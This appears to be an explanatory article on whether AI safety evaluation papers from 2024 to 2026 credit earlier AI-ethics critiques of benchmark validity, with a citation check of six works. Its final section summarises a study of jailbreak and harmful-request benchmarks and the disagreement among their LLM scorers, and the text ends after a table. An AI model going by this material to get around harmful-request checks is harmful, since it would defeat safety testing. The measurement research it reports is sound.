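# Do AI safety evaluation papers credit earlier critiques of benchmarks from AI ethics?

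## What is the dispute over credit about?

Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Around 2020 and 2021, several scholars associated with AI ethics, including Deborah Raji, Emily Bender, Su Lin Blodgett, Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach, argued that benchmarks often fail to measure what their makers say they measure. From 2024 on, researchers who test AI systems for dangerous capabilities and behaviour made similar points. The dispute is about whether the later researchers should credit the earlier ones, and whether they have.

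An exchange from early 2024 illustrates the dispute. On 22 January, Apollo Research, an organisation that works on AI alignment (roughly, making AI systems do what people want), published a call for more rigour in "evals", or evaluations of AI models. *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* pointed out that small changes to a prompt's layout can shift a model's score by a wide margin, yet companies, and perhaps soon lawmakers, meant to base decisions about releasing models on such scores. It called evals "a nascent field" and listed questions for it, beginning with "Are we measuring the right quantity?" For instance, how do the makers of a test for violent language know that it catches more than the most obvious cases? One paragraph did credit researchers on fairness and accountability with many years of evaluation work.

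The next month, AI Evaluation Digest, a newsletter about research on testing AI, published a reply in its *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024). Its writers applauded the initiative, said they supported the overall message, and added some comments on "culture, history, and reinventing the wheel".

The newsletter that made this complaint grew out of the AI evaluation community rather than AI ethics. Two months earlier, *2023 December “AI Evaluation” Digest* (AI Evaluation, 2023), from the newsletter's mailing list, named José Hernández-Orallo, Wout Schellaert and Nando Martínez-Plumed as contributors. Hernández-Orallo is a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation as a subject in its own right. Apollo might therefore have been repeating earlier work from AI ethics, from AI evaluation research, or from elsewhere, and the dispute is partly about which.

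### Benchmarks, safety evaluations and validity

Later writers tend to borrow their definition of a benchmark from one of the ethics-side critiques, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021). It describes a benchmark as a dataset combined with a metric, representing one or more tasks or abilities, that a community of researchers has adopted as a shared framework for comparing methods. By this definition, a test that nobody else uses is not a benchmark, and much of the paper's criticism concerns benchmark culture, the habit of treating scores on a few shared benchmarks as the measure of progress in AI.

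A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or tends to do, something dangerous or harmful. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, treat benchmarking and evals as separate traditions. To compare systems, benchmarkers hold the test conditions constant and usually report an average. Safety evaluators often look for the worst case instead, for example by red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke a system into harmful output. But the categories overlap. In comments to the US standards agency NIST, Apollo Research defined evaluations as "the systematic measurement of properties in AI systems", which would include benchmarks. Some benchmarks also test safety, and Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, describe these as curated datasets with scoring metrics for behaviour in risky scenarios. A critique of average scores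 may not apply to a search for the worst case, but anyone who runs either kind of test still has to explain what the result shows.

A benchmark score usually stands for a construct, an abstract property that nobody can observe directly and researchers have to infer from things they can observe. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give socioeconomic status, teacher effectiveness and a defendant's risk of reoffending as examples. Reasoning ability and safety are also constructs. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its makers say it measures.

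Suppose a school gives pupils half an hour to answer forty long word problems in a mathematics exam. Slow readers run out of time, so two pupils who are equally good at mathematics can get different marks. The exam is reliable, in that it gives similar results each time. But repeating it does not help, because the marks still depend heavily on reading speed, which the exam is not meant to measure.

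Jacobs and Wallach's notation shows why repetition fails. They write each measurement as the true value plus an error. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many measurements approaches the true value. The slow reader's error always lowers the score, so averaging over many sittings gives a more precise version of the wrong number. Jacobs and Wallach therefore liken reliability to precision in statistics, and validity to the absence of bias. They add that validity is always a matter of degree. An exam with shorter texts would be a better mathematics exam, though perhaps still not a pure one.

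Language models have the same problem. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that about a fifth require answers in a specific format that can itself be hard for a model to produce. A model that works out the right answer but gets the format wrong is in the same position as the slow reader.

Apollo's first question is about construct validity, though Apollo doesn't use the term. Its second, about how far anyone can trust the results, covers much of what social scientists call reliability. Three years earlier, Jacobs and Wallach had quoted nearly the same pair of questions from political science, "can it be repeated?" and "is it right?" The similarity is weak evidence of borrowing, because anyone who thinks hard about a test will probably arrive at both questions.

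### Who belongs to which side

AI ethics usually means the study of harms that AI systems do to people and groups, such as discrimination and decisions that nobody is accountable for. AI safety researchers study highly capable systems that people might misuse or fail to control. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces safety to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky and to the 2016 research agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It traces ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology.

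Neither "safety" nor "ethics" is a good label. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* that much safety work draws on effective altruism and longtermism, which are themselves positions in moral philosophy. Someone whom the police single out because of a biased system would surely call that a safety matter. Bristow et al. also list many groups that belong to neither camp, including security professionals, regulators and the open-source community.

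Publication data partly support the view that researchers don't divide neatly into safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and classed 51% of authors with at least two papers in the set as mixed. This somewhat overstates the overlap, because a single keyword from the other list was enough to make an author mixed, and only 9.5% of the papers were mixed. The result also depends on how papers are sorted. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a language model to assign each of 69,290 papers exactly one main class, based on definitions the two researchers supplied and describe as their main design decision. Under such a rule, a paper on whether a safety filter discriminates has to be classed as either safety or ethics.

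When judging credit, it is therefore safer to classify papers than people. The ethics-side critiques are a short list of named works. The later papers are those that report tests for danger or discuss how to run them, whoever wrote them. This still leaves awkward cases, such as the review by Bean and colleagues, which has authors at fourteen institutions, including the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. If that review properly credits the ethics-side critics, it is hard to say which camp deserves the praise.

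### Four senses of "credit"

People who argue about credit tend to conflate four things: knowing a work, using it, citing it, and recognising its authors as the originators of an idea. Sometimes a paper does all four. Bean and colleagues, for example, say they build on Raji and colleagues' definition of a benchmark, and they explain in a footnote which words they changed and why. This gives full credit, at least for the definition.

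More often, the four do not all occur together. A researcher can know a paper well and find no use for it. She can use an idea without knowing the paper it came from, since people pick up phrases like "construct validity" from talks, blog posts and colleagues. She can also cite a paper she has barely used, in a bracket with five others.

Citing earlier work without recognising its critique is the easiest case to miss, because anyone who checks only the reference list will find the work there and count it as credited. Li and colleagues cite Raji and colleagues' 2021 paper twice, for what a benchmark is and for what people commonly use benchmarks for. But when they list poor construct validity among the known shortcomings of safety benchmarks, the six works they cite for it all date from 2024 or later. This has an innocent explanation, since the sentence is about safety benchmarks and other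 recent tests, which hardly existed in 2021. Still, a newcomer who relied on that passage would conclude that Raji and her co-authors defined benchmarks and that other people later found fault with benchmarks.

Whether the ethics-side critics deserve recognition as originators is a harder question, because it is not obvious what they originated. Formal work on construct validity began in psychological testing, and the critics never claimed to have invented it. Jacobs and Wallach expected readers from the quantitative social sciences to know the material already, said in a footnote that some might wonder why they had written the paper, and called it a bridge between disciplines. Raji and colleagues wrote in the same year that people in machine learning had long acknowledged validity problems, though they agreed with others that the field generally neglected these problems.

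The critics can claim credit only for applying the concept to AI systems, which they did in detail, with their own arguments and case studies. A safety evaluator who cites only a psychometrics textbook credits the older source of the concept but not the critics who worked out what it meant for her field. Whether that is a fault depends on whether she used the critics' work.

### Four histories behind a missing citation

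A hypothetical evaluator publishes a test of hacking skill in 2025. She warns that high scores partly reflect how well a model produces the required output format, but cites none of the critiques from AI ethics. There are at least four possible explanations for the lack of citations.

A safety researcher might warn about benchmarks without citing the earlier critiques from AI ethics. This is rediscovery if she has never heard of the critiques and presents her warning as a new finding. It is unacknowledged influence if she picked up the point from a talk by a colleague who got it from Raji's paper. It is independent origin if she noticed the problem when her own test gave failing marks to models that had plainly broken into the target machine, and she reports it as a lesson from practice. It is a knowing omission if she remembers the critiques well from her student days but leaves them out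 because she thinks her readers distrust AI ethics.

Rediscovery and independent origin are similar, since in both the evaluator reached the idea without the earlier papers. They differ in whether she claims it is new. An evaluator who says "we ran into this" claims much less than one who says "nobody has noticed this", and only the second has reinvented the wheel in the sense that people complain about. That complaint is too mild for an evaluator who knowingly omits earlier work. It also doesn't fit unacknowledged influence, where the idea did come from earlier work, but by a route the evaluator may not be able to reconstruct.

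The reference list looks the same in all four cases. Researchers who have written about the gap between the fields mostly suspect ignorance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, warn that when researchers in two fields share venues but talk past each other, ideas from one field get "rediscovered" in the other without cross-citation. They describe this as a risk and do not measure how often it happens. Burden and colleagues partly blame vocabulary. A regulator may use "capability evaluation" to mean a test of whether a system is safe to deploy, while a business may use it to mean a test of whether the system can take over a certain task. Similarly, an evaluator who searches for "evals" and "dangerous capabilities" is unlikely to find a paper called *Measurement and Fairness*.

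### The years in question, and the missing count

The papers at issue date from 2024 to 2026, and the literature that an evaluator could fairly be blamed for missing grew quickly over that period. In January 2024 Apollo's researchers posed the validity problem as an open question. By November 2025 Bean and colleagues had reviewed hundreds of benchmarks for that problem and cited the 2021 critique. A year later Li and colleagues could treat the problem as common knowledge. Someone who overlooks the early critiques in 2026 has therefore also missed several later papers that could have led them there.

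No published study appears to have counted how often safety evaluation papers cite these particular critiques. In the large surveys of the two fields, Silva classified papers by topic, and Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship, which they preferred to citations partly because a citation is a noisy sign of how a work was received. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh come nearest. They used a language model to classify 3,555 papers, and it classified 60% of the safety papers as never referring to AI ethics and 75% of the ethics papers as never referring to AI safety. These figures describe whole fields, and a safety paper can refer to AI ethics, for example on biased hiring software, without mentioning the critiques of benchmarks.

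## What had the ethics-side critiques said by 2022?

Six papers contain the core of the ethics-side critiques. Two groups, with eight authors each and no overlap, wrote three papers apiece. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research co-wrote all three of one group's papers, which deal with measurement, or how to turn an abstract idea such as fairness into a number. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, co-wrote all three of the other group's papers, which deal with datasets, benchmarks and the habits of the people who use them. The groups cited each other, but they started from different complaints, so a later author can repeat one group's argument without drawing on the other's.

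### A term from psychological testing

The term "construct validity" dates from the early 1950s, when a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to decide what test makers should investigate before publishing a psychological test. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) call the term the committee's chief innovation and credit the idea to a subcommittee that included Meehl and R. C. Challman.

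The committee distinguished four types of validity. Cronbach and Meehl treat predictive and concurrent validity together because both depend on a criterion, a fact outside the test that the investigator wants to predict. For example, a company can give a questionnaire to applicants for sales jobs and later correlate their scores with how much they sold. Content validity depends on whether the questions are a fair sample of the subject. Construct validity is for cases such as anxiety, where there is no such criterion. The tester needs a theory of what anxious people do and has to show that the scores fit it.

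Psychologists often neglect construct validity, as some AI researchers have. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to test a measure against a network of expected relationships, and that as a result nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

### Risk scores that count arrests

Jacobs and Wallach argued that computer scientists largely lacked these tools and needed them. They wrote about systems that make decisions about people, and one of their main examples is COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. It combines information such as criminal history and drug involvement into a score from one to ten. Its makers had to define reoffending by something they could count, and chose a new arrest within two years.

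Suppose two districts each have 100 released defendants, and 30 in each commit another crime. The police patrol one district heavily and arrest 20 of the 30. In the other, they arrest 10. A program that predicted arrests perfectly would rate the first group twice as risky as the second, although both reoffend at the same rate. Its developers would find no error if they checked the predictions against the records, because the records also count arrests rather than crimes.

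Computer scientists usually test a model by checking its predictions on new data. Jacobs and Wallach instead check a measure's reliability and then seven kinds of validity.

| Kind of validity | What it asks | An example from Jacobs and Wallach |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | One teacher's rating rose from 6 to 96 out of 100 in a year, which is not plausible. |
| Content | Does the measure capture the whole construct and nothing else? | Arrest records leave out undetected crimes and include false arrests. |
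| Convergent | Does it agree with other, validated measures of the same construct? | COMPAS would probably agree with other scores that count arrests, which proves little. |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up some other construct by accident? | A US healthcare model used the cost of care as a stand-in for need, and only 18% of the patients it selected for extra help were Black. |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that the makers did not build into it? | Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally ill. |
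| Hypothesis | Do the results support what researchers believe about the construct? | Income as a stand-in for social status fits the link between low status and poor health, except for wealthy students with low incomes. |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the results? | COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. |

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the scheme to the use of language models to grade other models' output. Wallach and other colleagues restated the general argument for generative AI that year.

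Consequential validity is the most debatable of the seven. Jacobs and Wallach take it from Samuel Messick, a researcher on educational testing, who held that the consequences of using a measure are part of its validity. One could object that misusing a thermometer does not make it inaccurate. Jacobs and Wallach answer that measures of people also shape how society understands what they measure. If courts treat an arrest as a crime for long enough, "risk" comes to mean risk of arrest. Looking at consequences is also practical, because a harmful result is often the first sign of a bad stand-in, as it was with the healthcare costs.

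COMPAS also shows how a doubtful measure can become a benchmark. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) report that papers on algorithmic fairness commonly use a dataset of COMPAS cases because earlier papers did and researchers want to compare their algorithms with older ones. Researchers who do this treat arrests as the correct answers when they score their algorithms.

### Fairness as a disputed construct

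Jacobs and Wallach then apply the same approach to fairness. In 2016 ProPublica journalists found that COMPAS made different kinds of mistakes about Black and white defendants, and called it unfair. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that it was fair because a high score meant the same probability of reoffending in both groups.

Both can be right. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in group A will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in group B. A program labels 50 people in group A as high-risk, of whom 30 reoffend, and 20 people in group B, of whom 12 reoffend. The label is correct 60% of the time in each group, so it is fair by Northpointe's standard. But the program has wrongly labelled 20 of the 50 people in group A who do not reoffend (40%), and 8 of the 80 in group B (10%). Mathematicians showed that a score like COMPAS cannot meet both standards of fairness when the groups reoffend at different rates.

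Jacobs and Wallach see the debate over how to define fairness as a disagreement about what fairness is, and therefore about values. Many computer scientists treated it as a mathematical problem, and Jacobs and Wallach worry that the mathematics hides the choice of definition from the people it affects most. They ask researchers to say which understanding of fairness they are measuring, but not to agree on a definition first. Some traditions in measurement theory require such agreement, which Jacobs and Wallach think is impractical for ideas that people have argued about for millennia.

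### What 146 papers meant by "bias"

Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, checked whether researchers said what they were measuring. They searched the main archive of papers on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, for the words "bias" and "fairness", then followed citations in both directions to find papers the search had missed. They found 146 papers on social bias from before May 2020. For each, they recorded the harm cited as the reason for the work and the harm the technique addressed.

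The papers' motives and methods often did not match. Thirty papers gave as a motive what Blodgett and colleagues call allocational harm, in which a system distributes jobs, loans or other goods unfairly. Only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Many of the others measured stereotypes in word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a program represents words, and justified this by imagining what might happen if somebody used the embeddings to sort job applications. Another 23 papers gave only a vague motive or none. Another team would probably classify some of the papers differently, but a few changes could not close the gap between thirty and four.

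Blodgett and colleagues make three recommendations. Researchers should read work from outside NLP on language and social hierarchy. They should say which system behaviour is harmful, to whom and why. They should also involve the communities that the systems affect, and question why technologists hold the power to decide what gets built. The authors warn that researchers otherwise risk measuring whatever is convenient.

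Their case study is African-American English. Several research teams had found that language software worked less well on it, and two had found that toxicity detectors rated tweets in it as more offensive. Researchers could report either result as a drop in accuracy, as they would for any unusual kind of text. The two toxicity papers raised further concerns, such as that platforms might remove more of these speakers' posts. But according to Blodgett and colleagues, none of the papers drew on research on the dialect, racial hierarchy and prejudice about language. Their survey is partly a complaint about credit, since they accuse NLP researchers of ignoring other people's scholarship.

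### The Norwegian salmon

A year later, *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined the test items in four benchmarks that consist of paired sentences. In two of them, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, one sentence of each pair is supposed to express a stereotype and the other to contradict it or express it less strongly. The score is the share of pairs in which a language model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotypical sentence, and an ideal model is supposed to score 50%. The other two, WinoBias and Winogender, test whether a program is as accurate at identifying whom "he" or "she" refers to when the answer goes against occupational stereotypes as when it fits them.

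The item in the title comes from StereoSet. It opens with the sentence "I really like Norweigan salmon" and measures which of two sentences a model rates as more likely to come next. In one, an exchange student is the star of the art shows and drama performances, and in the other, the star of the football team. According to the dataset, the item tests for a stereotype about race.

It is hard to say what anyone could learn from the answer. Norwegians are not a race or a historically disadvantaged group, the opening is about fish, neither continuation relates to it, and there is a spelling mistake. There is also no obvious answer that an unbiased model should give.

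Four of the authors listed such flaws and labelled random samples of 100 tests from each of the larger benchmarks and all 120 from Winogender. They estimated how many tests had no flaws, and how many had none beyond basic problems such as typing errors, missing words and pairs that differ in more than one respect.

| Benchmark | Pairs | No flaws | No flaws, or only basic ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, within one sentence | 2,106 | 6% | 10% |
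| StereoSet, choice of next sentence | 2,123 | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 1,508 | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, solvable by grammar | 792 | 38% | 48% |
| WinoBias, needs world knowledge | 792 | 22% | 28% |
| Winogender | 120 | 58% | 59% |

The last column shows that the objections go beyond spelling, since good copy-editing would fix few of the items. Some of the remaining flaws suggest that the benchmark makers never settled what a stereotype is. One CrowS-Pairs item compares a Scottish horse with an American horse, and a StereoSet item contrasts a civil servant who is a bureaucrat at heart with one who is a beekeeper at heart. Other flaws concern how the makers turned the idea into sentences. "Vince was rich so he had very little money" is improbable for reasons unrelated to prejudice, and a wheelbarrow is more likely than a wheelchair to get stuck in gravel on a construction site, whatever a model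 has learned about disability.

A subtler problem affects StereoSet's whole design. Its items vary the description and keep the group the same, comparing, for example, "the mother was caring" with "the mother was mean". But the harmful belief is that mothers are more caring than fathers, which no item built this way can detect.

The scoring also has problems. Every pair counts equally, however harmful or harmless the stereotype, and the makers do not explain why a score of 50% would mean no bias. A model might also assign both sentences such low probabilities that it would never produce either, but the score would still count which one was more probable.

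Blodgett and colleagues asked whether each benchmark had any clear definition, which is an easier standard to meet than matching a definition of their own. The labels are still the critics' opinions, and the samples are small. The flaws would cancel out over thousands of items only if they were random, and flaws like the wheelbarrow push every model in the same direction.

### Everything in the whole wide world

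The ethics side's best-known paper on benchmarks takes its title from a 1974 children's book. In the book, Grover from *Sesame Street* visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. He walks through the Tall Hall, the Carrot Room and a room of things you find on a wall, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside.

Raji and colleagues think that AI researchers have treated limited benchmarks as tests of general ability. Their two cases are ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of English-language tasks. Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, called it an attempt to map the entire world of objects. In 2021 Microsoft announced that a model had beaten the human score on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

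How a benchmark's makers chose its contents matters a great deal. The makers of GLUE asked colleagues informally for suggestions, received 30, and dropped tasks that had licensing problems, had complicated formats, or were already too easy for models. The resulting benchmark has little on negation and nothing on pragmatics, the study of how people convey more than their words literally mean. The makers of ImageNet took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words that linguists built for another purpose. About 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States, and little more than 2% from China and India together. Other researchers found that searching for images in Hindi instead of English would have produced quite different pictures of weddings and even of spices.

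Raji and colleagues conclude that no dataset can measure general ability, and that expanding a dataset would not help. This seems too strong. Every exam is a finite sample, but a good mathematics exam supports conclusions about problems it does not contain, because the examiner knows what the subject consists of and chooses questions that represent it. Their better argument is that nobody did this for ImageNet or GLUE. They write that they would expect the makers of a real test of general ability to choose tasks systematically or with a theory of that ability in mind, but the tasks in these benchmarks look like whatever was easily available. This argument leaves open whether someone could build a better general benchmark.

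Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks, but would like them to return to testing whether a program can do a particular useful job, as the benchmarks for speech recognition and machine translation sponsored by the US military research agency DARPA did in the 1980s. For broader questions they recommend other methods, such as sets of test items that each probe a known difficulty, close study of a system's errors, and adversarial testing, in which testers look for the limits of what a system can do. They point out that the term "benchmark" comes from surveyors, who used such marks to map a landscape, not to find out who had walked the farthest.

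The same five authors had laid much of the groundwork for this a year earlier in a survey, *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020), which collected evidence that models do well on tests for the wrong reasons. For instance, models scored well on reading-comprehension tests when shown only part of each item, though a person shown the same part could do little more than guess. Attempts to remove such accidental clues don't always work. After researchers rearranged one dataset of questions about pictures to remove them, others found that randomly generated answers did well on the new version.

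Paullada and colleagues add that a benchmark can make a bad question look legitimate. A 2020 competition asked programs to rank German students by IQ and grades, using the students' short written answers. A program can probably find some pattern in such data. The organisers' choice of task suggested that the answers contained enough information to rank the students and that IQ was a relevant thing to measure about a person.

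### Leaderboards and stochastic parrots

In 2020 Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text learns the form of language (how words combine) but has no access to its meaning. According to Raji and colleagues, the two concluded that unless a benchmark is constructed carefully, a system may pass it by manipulating words, and researchers will mistake this for understanding.

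Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, extended the argument to leaderboards, the public rankings of systems by benchmark score. Most of the paper is about other problems with ever larger language models, including energy use and prejudice in the training text. In the passages on leaderboards, they argue that a high rank misleads people when nobody has asked how the system achieved it, and that competing for rank takes up effort researchers could have spent elsewhere. To show how much the field had concentrated on one approach, they estimate that about 26% of papers sampled from three leading NLP conferences since 2018 cited the paper that introduced BERT, a Google language model that had done very well on GLUE and similar tests.

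Leaderboards steer research. Raji and colleagues mention that computer chess led AI researchers of the 1960s to concentrate on searching through possible moves and neglect other problems, and that the US government spent more than $6.5 million on a face-recognition contest in the 1990s to attract researchers to the subject. It is harder to tell whether this steering does harm, because nobody knows what researchers would have done otherwise. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that the deep learning movement would not have happened without ImageNet. Language models have also improved so much since 2021 that it is hard to call the whole direction a mistake. Bender's group could answer that accuracy was never their only measure, and that a ranking by accuracy doesn't show who pays for the electricity or whose languages are left out.

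Bender and colleagues also come close to the concerns of later safety evaluators. In a footnote, they recommend a culture of evaluation that considers the worst case as well as averages and hand-picked successes. They also discuss the difficulties of testing models for bias. Auditors often score a model's output with another program that detects toxic language, but one such program rates sentences as more toxic when they merely mention a marginalised group. Auditors also have to know in advance which groups to look for, and these differ between cultures. Bender and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to certify a model as "safe" has to deal with the systems of power behind the harm, because people disagree about what is harmful.

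### Five claims to look for

Most of what these papers say about benchmarks comes down to five claims.

1. A benchmark score does not support a claim about general ability.
2. Researchers must define the construct before they write the test items.
3. Test items are often flawed.
4. Leaderboards steer research.
5. Benchmarks embed choices about whose interests count.

In the table below, "argues" means that a paper makes a case for the claim, and "touches on" means that it says something similar in passing or about a related subject.

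| Paper | 1. General claims | 2. Define first | 3. Flawed items | 4. Leaderboards | 5. Whose interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and Wallach, 2021 | touches on | argues | – | – | argues |
| Blodgett and colleagues, 2020 | touches on | argues | – | – | argues |
| Blodgett and colleagues, 2021 | touches on | argues | argues | touches on | argues |
| Paullada and colleagues, 2020 | argues | touches on | argues | argues | argues |
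| Raji and colleagues, 2021 | argues | touches on | touches on | argues | argues |
| Bender and colleagues, 2021 | argues | touches on | touches on | argues | argues |

Wallach's group argued for the need to define constructs, and Bender's group criticized overblown claims and leaderboards. *Measurement and Fairness* is the wrong paper to cite for the view that leaderboards distort research, and Raji's museum paper is the wrong one for the seven kinds of validity.

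All six papers argue that somebody's interests shape the numbers, though Jacobs and Wallach say this of measures in general, not of AI benchmarks. This is the claim a purely technical critic is least likely to reach, because someone who finds a misspelled item or an inflated headline has no particular reason to ask who chose the items and whom they left out.

### What the critics borrowed

The critics did not always cite the oldest source for the ideas they borrowed. Jacobs and Wallach cite Messick, the psychologist Jane Loevinger and several political scientists. They take the view that validity is a matter of degree from Loevinger's 1957 work. They do not cite Cronbach and Meehl's paper, the classic statement of construct validity. Blodgett and colleagues, in the salmon paper, rely on Jacobs and Wallach and on two political science articles. Raji and colleagues cite Jacobs and Wallach and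 a 1998 article from an operations management journal, but neither Messick nor Cronbach and Meehl.

So the critics learned about construct validity partly from later writers and credited those writers. Few people would call this a failure of credit. By the same standard, a safety evaluator who learned about validity from a recent review and cites that review has done nothing wrong, even if the review took the idea from Jacobs and Wallach. The critics' example is a weaker defense for an evaluator who cites nobody.

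The individual claims also have different histories. The demand to define a construct before measuring it is ordinary measurement theory. Jacobs and Wallach mainly added the point that a dispute between two fairness formulas can be a dispute about values. Machine learning researchers had long complained about leaderboards. Raji and colleagues quote one complaint from 1995, about dull papers that report tiny improvements, and another from 2012 by Kiri Wagstaff, who asked whether botanists had any use for the iris classifiers that so many researchers were perfecting. NLP researchers had been exposing accidental clues in test items since at least 2018. Raji and colleagues support the view that no dataset is neutral by citing the feminist philosopher of science Donna Haraway, who argued in 1988 that all knowledge comes from a particular standpoint.

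Much of what the ethics-side critiques had added by 2022 was new evidence. One critique compared the motives and methods of 146 papers on bias, and another checked four bias benchmarks pair by pair against a list of flaws. Nobody had done either before. A later author who uses those findings clearly should cite them.

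## Do safety evaluation papers from 2024 to 2026 cite these critiques?

Of six works on safety evaluation checked, three cite at least one of the critiques from AI ethics. They do so mostly to support the point that a score may not measure what people think it measures. None cites the critiques for the view that leaderboards steer research, or that benchmarks embed choices about whose interests count.

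### Six works and their references

Each of the six works checked had to appear between January 2024 and November 2026, deal with tests of what AI systems can do or tend to do, and discuss what such tests measure. The earliest is Apollo Research's call for a science of evals. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues for testing AI agents on long, messy tasks in the real world. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure tendencies such as risk-seeking. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses a well-known measure of AI progress from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Safety Benchmarks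 as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) compares benchmarks that test whether models comply with harmful requests.

We searched each work's references for the six critiques from 2020 and 2021, then read the sentences that cite them. For Yu and colleagues, we searched the 92 general references but not the separate list of benchmarks they reviewed.

| Work | Date | Authors' institutions | Critiques among the references | What the authors cite them for |
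|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | January 2024 | Apollo Research | none | – |
| Kapoor and colleagues | 2026 | Princeton, UK AI Security Institute and others | Jacobs and Wallach; Raji and colleagues | Both: limited construct validity (closest to claim 1) |
| Yu and colleagues | 2026 | Technical University of Munich, Cornell | Jacobs and Wallach; Raji and colleagues | Jacobs and Wallach: metrics that differ from real harm (closest to claim 2). Raji: what a benchmark is |
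| Romero-Alvarado and colleagues | 2026 | Technical University of Valencia, Cambridge and others | none | – |
| Nguyen and Fithian | October 2026 | University of California, Berkeley | none | – |
| Khan and Hadfield-Menell | November 2026 | MIT | Jacobs and Wallach; Blodgett and colleagues, 2021; Raji and colleagues | Jacobs and Wallach: claim 2. Blodgett: claims 2 and 3. Raji: no stated claim |

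There are seven citations in total: three of *Measurement and Fairness*, three of Raji's *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, and one of the Norwegian salmon paper. The other three critiques, *Language (Technology) is Power*, *Data and its (dis)contents* and *Stochastic Parrots*, are not cited. Matching a citation to one of the five claims takes some judgement, because papers often cite a critique for "construct validity" in general, which covers more than one claim.

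The six works were hand-picked, so they cannot be used to estimate the share of all safety evaluation papers that cite the critiques. That share is probably less than half, since people who write about validity at length have more reason than most to look up earlier work on it. Five of the six works also come from a single year, so the sample cannot show whether citing the critiques has become more common.

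### Five benchmarks and five scorers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite more of the critiques than anyone else in the sample, and also tested part of the critics' argument. They studied five benchmarks: HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions. Each has a set of harmful requests and a scorer, another language model with instructions for deciding whether an answer is unsafe. All five take their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI companies.

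Harmfulness is a construct, so a scorer has to infer it from signs such as whether the model gave usable details. To measure how much a model's result depends on the requests and how much on the scorer, Khan and Hadfield-Menell had 13 open models answer every request once, then had every scorer judge every answer. This gave 25 combinations of request set and scorer, only five of which are the benchmarks as originally released.

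The scorers gave very different ratings to the same answers. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer rated 97% of the answers to its own requests as unsafe. The figure was about 45% with StrongREJECT's scorer, 35% with HarmEval's, 29% with HEx-PHI's and 12% with JailbreakBench's. The scorers apply different standards. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer marks almost anything that looks like an answer as unsafe, while JailbreakBench's requires specific harmful details.

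Changing the scorer made more difference than changing the requests. A model's unsafe rate had a typical standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points across scorers when the requests were held constant, compared with 9.9 points across sets of requests when the scorer was held constant. But the pattern held for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call it suggestive. The choice of benchmark hardly affected which models ranked safest and least safe, but it did affect the middle of the ranking, where one model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine positions.

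They then asked whether the benchmarks measure the particular harms they name. Two benchmarks that measure privacy violations should rank the models similarly on privacy. Those two rankings should also be more similar to each other than either is to the same benchmark's ranking on another harm, such as fraud. Otherwise the results depend more on the benchmark than on the harm. The table gives the average correlations between rankings for six of the ten categories.

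| Category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

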